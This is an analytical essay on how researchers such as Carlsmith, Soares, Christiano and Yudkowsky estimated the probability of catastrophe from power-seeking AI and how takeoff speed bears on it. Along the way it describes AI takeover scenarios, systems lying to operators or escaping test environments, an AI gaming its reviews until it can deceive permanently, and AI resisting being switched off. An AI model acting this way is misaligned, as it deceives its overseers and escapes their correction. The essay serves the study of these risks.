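Like Bostrom, Carlsmith expects a system with the wrong objectives to seek power in at least some circumstances, because power helps with almost any objective. Each of his premises is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
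| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

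Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise is his own forecast, informed by several Open Philanthropy studies. In one of them, Ajeya Cotra put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for much of the work people want AI to do, and because training might produce them even if nobody asked for them. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of narrow systems will do that work instead.

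Premise 3 depends on what counts as safe. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation it could physically encounter. But under the premise, a system only has to behave well in the situations it does encounter, and developers can restrict those, monitor the system and give it reasons to cooperate. He found the difficulty of meeting this weaker standard much harder to judge, so he put the premise no higher than 40%.

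Carlsmith illustrates the pressure to deploy unsafe systems with a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. They will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who supplies food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more of either. Scientists keep them in a laboratory at first. Then a pandemic starts, or a rival country begins using its own chimpanzees, and the disadvantages of refusing their help grow. Nobody is deceived, and the chimpanzees don't have to become any cleverer during the story.

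The probability drops between premises 4 and 5 because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than humanity permanently losing control. Carlsmith thought a world that had suffered such damage would be in serious trouble but might still recover.

A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, a laboratory might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases, which makes his overall estimate about 6% or 7%. He was unsure of all these numbers. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

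### Where takeoff speed enters

Carlsmith does not mention takeoff speed in any of the premises. He separates five ideas that discussions of takeoff often treat as one: a fast takeoff, a discontinuous takeoff (much faster than past trends would suggest), a takeoff that leaves a single group far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. A takeoff could be fast and still follow past trends, with several companies about equally advanced throughout. He thought each idea could make an important difference, but he assumed none of them because he believed serious risks could arise without any.

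Carlsmith's report estimates the probability of catastrophe but not of a fast takeoff. He called the plausibility of very rapid progress through automated AI research "a very open question".

Speed still matters to premises 4 and 5, mainly through what he calls warning shots, in which people catch a fairly weak system lying to its operators or trying to escape from a test environment. He expected a good number of these before any trillion-dollar failure, so premise 4 can be true only if people respond inadequately. In a fast takeoff, less time passes between the first warning shots and systems that nobody can stop. The world is also in greater upheaval, and a lead of a few months is worth more because AI improves further during those months. Explaining premise 5, he says that disempowerment is far from certain, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". Like Shah and Christiano, he evidently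 thought a fast takeoff was more dangerous.

Carlsmith was less reassured by a slow takeoff than Shah had been. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that its trainers won't detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what their operators will catch, so warning shots could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained, and people might conclude that they had solved it. Some developers would also go ahead knowing the danger. He compared this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

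An invented example shows how much takeoff speed could affect the total. Suppose the 40% for premise 5 is a weighted average of 70% for a fast takeoff and 30% for a gradual one, which implies a 25% chance of a fast takeoff given the first four premises. Someone who became certain of a gradual takeoff would then lower their total from 5.1% to 3.9%, and someone who became certain of a fast one would raise it to 9%. If they also raised premise 4 from 65% to 80% because they expected a fast takeoff, the total would reach about 11%. With these numbers, someone would have to change their mind about takeoff almost completely to double the estimate.

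### A reviewer who thought the danger needed "foom"

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the report and give their own probabilities for its premises. One reviewer, Aschenbrenner (2021), rejected the claim that serious risk doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which gives his views as of about July 2021, he wrote that the scenarios for doom rely on either many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for years or "foom".

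His reason was that others already keep powerful agents with bad goals in check, and he gave China and Amazon as examples of such agents. He expected a dangerous AI to emerge in a world full of other advanced systems, including specialised ones for cyber defence, which people could use against it. If it began to do serious damage, governments could cut off its supply of chips or bomb its data centres. He also thought that societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology, and cited the suspension of a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects. He thought the argument that a much cleverer AI would overcome all this presupposed a sudden jump by one system. He agreed that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like the present one.

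In his replies, in the same document, Carlsmith separates two claims. One is that a single system becomes so capable that it takes over the world. The other is that if nobody finds a way to align AI that stays competitive as systems improve, misaligned systems in general will come to outmatch people and the tools people control. His report depends only on the second. Humans compete constantly and no single human rules the planet, but chimpanzees still have no power over their own future. He imagines a world of evenly matched AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, that keep one another in check but leave no room for people.

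Aschenbrenner also doubted that many different systems would fail in the same way, since the American and Chinese militaries, for instance, would build theirs to fight each other. Carlsmith answered that the failures could share a cause without any collaboration, because if no one knows how to build an aligned APS system, every APS system that people build will be misaligned.

This reply shows that catastrophe doesn't require foom, but not that catastrophe is likely in a gradual takeoff. It assumes that alignment remains unsolved as AI systems become steadily more capable, although developers would have years of experience with weaker systems in which to solve it. Carlsmith conceded part of this. In a slower takeoff with many systems, he expected complicated bargaining between people and misaligned AIs that were not yet very powerful, and he called that a source of comfort.

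Aschenbrenner accepted three of the six probabilities. He lowered premise 1 from 65% to 25%, premise 5 from 40% to 20%, and premise 6 from 95% to 50%:

0.25 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ 0.5%

Aschenbrenner's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. The two differed most on premise 1, whether anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, although Aschenbrenner's comments concentrate on foom and deception. His lower figure for premise 1 divides the total by 2.6, compared with 2 for premise 5 and 1.9 for premise 6. With Carlsmith's figure for premise 1, Aschenbrenner's total would be about 1.3%.

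His remark about the garage also implies an upper limit on the probability he gave such an event. If the event would certainly disempower humanity, and disempowerment had a 50% chance of being catastrophic, then a total of 0.5% means the event had at most a 1% chance of happening by 2070. He added that research into how likely foom and correlated deception are could substantially change his probability of doom. Like Shah in 2019, he had said in advance that his estimate should change with his view of takeoff speed.

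Shah also assigned probabilities to the six premises, before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that his numbers gave a 3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He then decided that he had set premise 4 too low and moved to about 4%. He said he differed from Carlsmith mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies. A gradual takeoff had been his biggest reason for optimism in 2019, so his view of takeoff may account for some of this difference, but we can't tell how much from the six premises.

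### Whether the premises bias the answer

Carlsmith lists several ways splitting an argument into steps can mislead. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. They are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, and each added premise then lowers the total further. Six premises at 99% multiply to 94%, for example, while someone uncomfortable going above 90% gets 53%. To test for this, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted the test was worth much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

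The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that the premises describe a path to catastrophe, which encourages readers to think about whether some particular AI system will break free and take over. He thought it better to start from the good outcome. Humanity is safe only once no one will deploy a system that could disempower it. Getting there means dealing with every company and government that might build one, including those that learn how years after the leaders. Lifland suspected that people who think about the path to disaster give too little weight to the number of these actors. He was building on a complaint by MIRI's Nate Soares that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as requiring many things to go wrong, when avoiding it might require many things to go right.

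Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse aligned AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important and that his report could have made this clearer.

In principle the two approaches should give the same answer, since the probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it must add up to one. But Lifland's numbers were much higher:

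0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 30%

Lifland agreed with Carlsmith about premises 1 and 6. Most of the difference comes from premise 3, which he raised from 40% to 75%, and premise 5, which he raised from 40% to 80%. This doesn't establish that Carlsmith's framing caused the lower estimate, because Lifland might simply have been more pessimistic about alignment. But the six premises do little to constrain the total, since Aschenbrenner and Lifland both used them and reached totals that differ by a factor of nearly 60.

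People who assigned probabilities to the premises may not have meant the same things by them. Aschenbrenner accepted 40% for premise 3, but he was thinking mostly of systems with slightly flawed goals, such as one that maximises economic output and neglects opera. He also said his figures for premises 5 and 6 depended on whether he counted a takeover by such systems as disempowerment. Counting it would raise his figure for premise 5 and lower his figure for premise 6.

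### The revision of May 2022

Carlsmith's estimates from April 2021 and May 2022 are almost directly comparable because they have the same deadline and cover nearly the same event. But in the May 2022 note he doesn't explain the increase, give new probabilities for the premises or mention takeoff speed, so the note provides no evidence that the increase came from a change in his view of takeoff.

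For Carlsmith's estimate to rise from 5.1% to 10%, the product of his six premises' probabilities would have had to grow by a factor of 1.95. Certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise it only to 7.9%, as would certainty about premise 4. Certainty about incentives would raise it to 6.4%, and certainty that disempowerment would be catastrophic to 5.4%. Only premises 3 and 5 could have produced the full increase alone, because both started at 40%. Either would have had to rise to about 78%, close to the values Lifland chose.

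A shorter timeline therefore can't explain the whole increase if the two figures describe the same event, which isn't clear. The 5% covers only cases in which all six premises hold, while one version of the note gives his "overall probability" of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. It may be fairer to compare that with the 6% or 7% he reached by adding other cases. Reaching 10% from 7% takes an increase by a factor of only 1.43, and raising premise 1 from 65% to 93% would be enough if the other cases became more likely in the same proportion.

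Small changes to several premises could have raised Carlsmith's estimate above 10%. If he had raised premises 1 and 4 from 65% to 75%, premise 2 from 80% to 92%, and premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 46%, and left premise 6 unchanged, the product would have been 10.4%. Small changes in the same direction are plausible because one piece of news can affect several premises. Someone who came to think alignment was harder, for instance, would probably raise premises 3, 4 and 5 together.

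"More than 10%" also has no upper limit. A new figure of 11% would be just outside the range in which his central estimate already varied with his mood, while 25% would be a clear change of view. Even a real doubling wouldn't mean the first estimate had been careless. In a later essay on updating, Carlsmith noted that, in theory, you should never be more than 50% confident that your probability for something will later double. Under that rule, someone at 5% could think they had up to a 50% chance of later reaching 10%.

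In April 2021 the premises were useful because they let critics say exactly where they disagreed. Aschenbrenner's dispute with Carlsmith turned out to be partly about timelines, which Aschenbrenner's comments on foom would not have suggested. The premises became less useful in this way after Carlsmith raised his overall estimate without updating the six probabilities behind it. *AI probability trees*, a summary of his argument on LessWrong, lists the original probabilities with a warning that he no longer fully endorses them. Multiplying them gives 5%, less than half of his estimate by then.

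New probabilities for the six premises would have shown whether Carlsmith had become more worried about timelines, alignment or society's ability to recover. They still might not have shown whether his views on takeoff speed played a part, because his estimate for premise 5 could have risen if he expected a faster takeoff or if he lost confidence in how governments would respond to a slow one. To distinguish these explanations, he would have had to publish his probability of a fast takeoff and separate estimates for premises 4 and 5 under fast and gradual takeoffs.

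## 2021 to 2022: MIRI's high estimates and the debate over takeoff

Carlsmith gave no separate estimates for fast and gradual takeoffs in his 2021 report, but he soon asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, for something close to them. Soares had criticized the report in long comments. He agreed that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5%, but he thought that number "much too low" and put the chance at about 77%.

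### Soares's numbers

Soares started from the shorter, three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | about 77% |

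Timelines account for little of the difference. Replacing Carlsmith's figure for the first premise with Soares's multiplies Carlsmith's total by only 1.3, compared with 2.7 for the second premise and almost 5 for the third. If people can build such systems by 2070, catastrophe is about 90% likely on Soares's numbers and about 7% likely on Carlsmith's. Soares said that most of his remaining 23% was the chance that AI would take longer than he expected, which would only postpone the danger.

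Soares had in mind AI that can think long and deeply enough to invent something that would kill everyone, which he admitted was a scarier category than Carlsmith's. This difference may explain some of the gap between their estimates for the last two premises.

Soares thought alignment could fail without being extraordinarily hard, as long as it was too hard to finish between the time the first team built a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deployed one. He compared hoping it would turn out easy to hoping one's code will have no bugs. He also expected the people in charge to behave badly under pressure and to convince themselves that a plainly unsafe system was safe.

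On the third premise, he doubted that the world would get useful warnings. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds would complete in as many hours, and developers might cross the equivalent gap in a weekend. If a warning did come, he expected governments to fail to act on it. Covid had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he saw no sign that the world would ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

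Takeoff speed affects both arguments, and Soares acknowledged that he might consider the range narrow because he was more inclined than Carlsmith to expect rapid gains. He expected them mainly because he thought the usefulness of thinking rises sharply at certain points as its quality slowly improves, and less because AI would speed up AI research beforehand.

Carlsmith replied that aeroplanes also either fly or don't, yet the first ones flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years to develop planes that were useful for crossing oceans. He expected researchers to spend years with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem. He found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed out that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had provoked a strong reaction. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could readily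 imagine research bans and threats to bomb data centres.

He suspected that takeoff was an important source of their disagreement, and asked how Soares's optimism would change if takeoff were slower or if it were harder for one system to overpower the world. The published comments don't break Soares's estimate down this way, and the breakdown can't be worked out from the 90% alone. If Soares gave a fast takeoff an 80% chance and thought it 98% likely to end in catastrophe, his figure for a gradual takeoff would be about 58%, but if he thought speed made no difference, it would be 90%.

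### Whether multiplying steps hides the risk

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method. Carlsmith had acknowledged that adding premises can artificially lower the final probability, but Soares worried that his 5% came mostly from this effect. With a cautious 50% for each premise, six premises give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

He thought people should become much more confident as they move down the list, because if the first few steps of a detailed prediction come true, whatever caused them probably makes the later ones likely too. He also suggested listing the things humanity needs to survive. For illustration, he gave three requirements probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leave a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith had tried rewording his argument in terms of survival, but his version required only one of several things to go right, so the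 format still favoured a low estimate of risk.

Soares tested the effect on himself by quickly assigning numbers to all six of Carlsmith's premises. He got 69%, eight points below the 77% he got with three premises. That is some evidence for the bias he described, but the difference is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Most of that gap must come from what the two men believed about AI and people.

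Carlsmith answered that some arguments do have many parts. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you is making several claims, and it is right to multiply their probabilities. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two parts, since somebody has to build the AI and everybody then has to lose control or die. If one cause would make several premises true together, he preferred to make that cause a premise.

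The three causes he named were a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in how the world responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. He agreed that a fast takeoff could raise several of his six probabilities at once, which his separate estimates did not show.

Carlsmith also said he had been thinking about raising his estimate for premise 5, because AI that does a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to take over completely than he had assumed. Premise 5 is one of two premises that could each have raised his total from 5% to 10% on their own. Such a revision is a plausible reason for his unexplained increase of May 2022, but he didn't say he had made it.

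### The survey of May 2021

Soares's estimate was high even among people who worked on AI risk. In May 2021 his colleague Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 of them, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, along with some people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, and none gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

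In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger compared the groups' answers to the question about AI systems that don't do what people want. The mean at MIRI was 80%, against about 21% at OpenAI and 28% among everyone outside MIRI who gave an affiliation. Only five people identified themselves as working at MIRI, and they answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Even the lowest of these is two and a half times the median for the other named organisations. But the five disagreed a good deal among themselves, with odds ranging from about two to one (66%) to 49 to one (98%).

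The survey also partly tested Bensinger's 2017 guess that at least 80% of safety researchers would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Among respondents from roughly the organisations he had in mind, 58% did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that he should have hedged his guess more.

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) had asked 135 researchers related questions in August 2020 and received 75 replies. One of the organisers reported a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. Their definition included people misusing AI, so the numbers should have been higher than Bensinger's.

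MIRI's share of the respondents explains part of this. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were MIRI staff, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. But removing those five answers only lowers Bensinger's mean from about 40% to about 35%. He noticed that Clarke and colleagues had offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. His position at MIRI may have pushed answers to his survey higher.

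Bensinger did not ask about takeoff speed, and no respondent he quoted with the results gave it as the reason for an estimate. Several respondents were more worried that developers would ignore good safety research or apply it badly. The survey therefore shows that MIRI's staff were unusually pessimistic, but not that this was because they expected a faster takeoff.

### The conversations of late 2021

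That autumn Yudkowsky held a series of long written conversations with people who disagreed with him. In a transcript that MIRI (2021) posted on 22 November, he responds line by line to Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" and then argues with him about it. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, which introduces part of the debate, says that Christiano expects continuous progress and Yudkowsky expects a phase transition around human-level intelligence.

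Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) thought this wording was disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI's large effects are further in the future. The effects come early only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the history of AI showed. On 21 September, Christiano pointed to rating lists for chess programs, and to Go programs that had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015, though with much less effort behind them. On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that had reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view in a part of AI where DeepMind had already made a substantial effort. Two weeks earlier, he had mentioned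 another result as slight evidence for Christiano's view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet. Yudkowsky proposed several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought people would have to face the alignment problem before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky, if right, would win that bet only when the end of the world was close, and would have little time to use the money.

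Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about more basic ideas. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky argued that the ideas of recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving itself) and consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes) apply to real systems. Ngo thought these ideas were wrong, or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

This dispute also affects estimates of catastrophe at a given takeoff speed, because consequentialist planning is a reason to expect an AI to seek power whether takeoff is fast or slow. Someone whom Ngo persuaded on both points would lower P(F) and both conditional estimates of catastrophe, so the change in their view of takeoff would explain only part of the fall in their total estimate.

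### Christiano's interview of December 2021

Christiano explained how takeoff related to his own fears in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, meaning that he expected this share of humanity's potential to be lost, averaged over good and bad outcomes. He thought the worst kind of failure would destroy close to 100% of that potential. If every failure were that bad, his estimate would imply roughly a 10% to 20% chance of failure, and if some were less severe, the chance would be higher.

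In 2019 he had described alignment as "like 10% doominess". The low end of the newer range is also 10%, and both phrases are too vague to show that his estimate changed.

Christiano expected one to five years to pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance it would take one month. Christiano based his estimate on the speed of existing research. If human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year, then AI that matches them at this work adds roughly a second team of the same size, and the next doubling takes about six months. Progress keeps accelerating after that, but it starts at a pace of months rather than weeks. He also expected AI to be one of the world's most important industries by then, and imagined a $500 billion project at Google with governments watching closely.

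Filan asked what difference it would make if everyone was watching. Christiano said the story was still pretty scary and that he didn't know if this changed his level of fear much.

He argued that gradual progress might not help, using the example of an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fakes a week's results, the manager can start reviewing a month at a time, and the faking stops. Each time a longer review catches a new trick, the employee behaves better but still cares only about reviews. An AI that developers corrected this way would have a good record for years, until it could deceive them permanently or take control of the reviews. At every stage, the developers would have had a fix that worked on every problem they had seen.

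Christiano did think it would matter a lot if people got no useful evidence about alignment before a fast takeoff, as in some versions of the story where every misaligned system pretends to be aligned. He suggested that this lack of evidence might matter more than whether the rapidly improving system was small and obscure or large and famous. But he found the arguments for this scenario unconvincing, because some misaligned systems might have smaller ambitions and cheat in ways that people could catch and study.

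For Christiano, the gap between p(D|F) and p(D|G) seems to have depended largely on how much people could learn in time. A three-year takeoff in which nobody learned anything useful would be nearly as frightening as a fast one. This fits the small gap implied by his 2018 and 2019 numbers.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question on which their probabilities differed, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem in one of them. Yudkowsky had said at least 16% for gold, and Christiano treated this as 16%.

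Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought an AI gold medal was unlikely, so either outcome would be limited evidence about whose judgement to trust. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so by Christiano's count a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16%.

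Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that it would be significant evidence that social factors and engineering effort, rather than a slow, smooth scaling of machine learning, would limit takeoff.

He had given the same 30% for a fast takeoff in 2018, so his stated takeoff view had barely moved in four years. His planned update from 30% to 50% if an AI won a gold medal implies that he considered a win about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in other worlds. Given his overall probability of 8% for a gold medal, that means about 13% in the hard-takeoff worlds and 6% in the rest. If no AI had won, his 30% would have fallen only to about 28%.

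If his gap was 17 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration using his 2019 figures, raising P(F) from 30% to 50% would add only about 3.4 points to his estimate of catastrophe.

No AI had reached a gold-medal score when the research organisation Epoch AI previewed the 2025 contest in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Google's AlphaProof had come closest, solving four of the six problems in 2024. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six, enough for gold. Neither model solved the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule.

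A comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, apparently in Christiano's words, had said he would concede if there was a credible announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough problems correctly for gold. According to a commenter on his original post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

That settled the bet in Yudkowsky's favour, but it didn't settle whether Christiano was right about takeoff. Christiano had said in advance that he would change his view less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He had also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. After the result, another commenter had lost track of which underlying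 views the two men had been trying to test.

### "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to make the attempt more dignified. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, since both double the odds. Someone who thinks success very unlikely can still use this measure to see which actions help. He warned against inventing optimistic assumptions to stay motivated, and against acting unethically out of desperation.

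The post's date left readers unsure how much of it Yudkowsky meant. Bensinger explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the title and the final answer were jokes but the pessimism was real. The post's references to a 0% chance of survival were not literal. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, disputes the attitude more than the forecast. Its author found the framing depressing and doubted that it would help, even if humanity was very likely doomed.

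Yudkowsky gave more of his reasons in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He would accept an AI that could carry out one task powerful enough to prevent later disasters, as long as the chance of it killing more than a billion people was below 50%. He thought developers were on course to miss even this standard, because they had to succeed on their first attempt with a system capable of killing everyone, and if they failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

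He thought tests on weaker systems would not solve this, because methods that work on a system too weak to be dangerous may fail on one that is smarter and has different options. In particular, he doubted that training an AI to accept correction would still work at higher levels of intelligence, since letting people switch it off conflicts with almost any plan it might have. He also thought it would not be enough for one careful laboratory to refuse to continue, because he expected about five others to become able to destroy the world within two years of the leader.

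A fast takeoff makes several of these problems worse. Yudkowsky thought rapid gains were likely and could cause many safety measures to fail at about the same time. But the argument about the first dangerous system doesn't depend on rapid gains. Even if takeoff lasts ten years, some system will be the first that can kill everyone, and its developers will have tested it only in situations where it couldn't.

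A gradual takeoff changes how closely the first system capable of a treacherous turn resembles the one before it. Christiano expected experience with the earlier system to be a good guide, which it should be if the two are nearly alike. But that experience may be misleading if a small difference in ability is enough for a treacherous turn. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky about this could stop expecting a fast takeoff and still be very pessimistic.

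### What had changed at MIRI

The 2022 posts made Yudkowsky's pessimism much better known, but they don't show how far his estimate had moved. He gave no probability of catastrophe in his 2013 report, and the "0%" of 2022 wasn't literal. The main evidence of a change is Bensinger's statement that Yudkowsky and Soares had moved over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier".

Soares's estimates are slightly better documented. According to Bensinger, the *Financial Times* reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of people programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His probability of success rose to at least 10% for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation and some of the important people impressed him. It fell again after the political situation deteriorated and he decided those people were less capable than he had thought. By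 2021 he gave about a 90% chance of catastrophe if people could build dangerous AI by 2070, and he suspected his numbers were still too low.

These figures describe slightly different events, since people could lack sufficient safeguards and still get lucky. But Soares's estimate clearly fell and then rose again, and the reasons Bensinger reported for both changes concern how well people and institutions would respond, not takeoff speed or timelines.

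Disappointment with alignment research was another cause. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research effort MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". In a discussion published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that nearly everyone in the field was avoiding the real difficulties and doing work that would be useless for superintelligence. He praised Christiano as one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, but said Christiano's ideas were all wrong.

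MIRI's leaders had also become more willing to state these views in public. Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think humanity's chances would be better if people working on the problem spoke more candidly. He had earlier suggested that many researchers held back because calling a risk likely makes someone sound like a crank, while calling it unlikely but worth taking seriously makes them sound like a sober scientist. Pessimists might also fear causing a panic or being accused of it.

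If he was right, estimates published before 2021 understated what people believed, and some of the apparent rise afterwards was only greater openness. The evidence for this is mixed. One participant in the survey discussion pointed out that three earlier surveys had also produced lower numbers than Bensinger's, even though they were anonymous and so posed no risk to respondents' reputations.

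## 2023 to 2024: Christiano, Ngo and Carlsmith restate their estimates after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within two months, Christiano and Carlsmith had both written again about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, and neither reported a new view of takeoff speed. Christiano distinguished several events that journalists and readers had been treating as one. Carlsmith asked why seeing a powerful AI system should frighten someone who had expected it to arrive.

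### Christiano's three totals

In April 2023 Christiano published "My views on 'doom'", a short list of probabilities. People had misinterpreted a few numbers he gave on a podcast, so he answered several versions of the question in one place.

Christiano said the future after an AI takeover might not be terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

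| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures |

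The totals can't be added together because a takeover that kills most people within ten years counts in all three rows. To reach 46%, Christiano started with his estimate for any takeover, whether or not people die, and added 9% for mass death from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He then added 15% for futures that go wrong in some other way while technology is changing very fast. His examples were a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and people "driving ourselves crazy".

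Takeover therefore makes up slightly less than half of the 46%. Christiano would not have described the deaths in the 9% as deaths "from AI", but they would come soon after AI arrived, and he wasn't sure most people would find the distinction comforting. One reader asked what to call the 46%, since by Christiano's own account most of it wasn't from AI. Another objected to the word "irreversibly" because an immortal dictator might use AI to rule for a thousand years and then lose power, a future that is neither good nor permanently ruined.

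Christiano admitted that he had treated the 9% as a probability of extinction when he calculated the 46%, even though the 20% was his probability that more than half of all humans die. He also said only the 15% for takeover by systems humans build had much to do with his day job. He didn't recommend that anyone defer to that estimate, let alone the others.

### Where the "20%" and the "50%" came from

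Christiano told the podcast *Bankless* that the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die was something like 10% to 20%. Al-Sibai reported this in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, a headline that gives only the top of the range. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, keeps a list of well-known people's p(doom) values. Its entry for Christiano has a note that cumulative risks go to 50% at human-level AI.

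Christiano's 10% to 20% in the headline and 50% on PauseAI's list are for different outcomes, though a reader who saw both could easily conclude that he had more than doubled his estimate. Both figures fit the beliefs he set out in April. The 10% to 20% is closest to his 11% for a takeover that kills most people, and the 50% is closest to his 46% for any irreversible damage. PauseAI's note for the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton concerns a third outcome, the end of humanity within 20 years, so a reader can't rank Hinton and Christiano by their places on the list.

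Even people who followed the subject closely had mixed up the questions. One commenter under the post, whose own estimate was 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and found that the two disagreed less than expected.

### Whether Christiano had become more pessimistic

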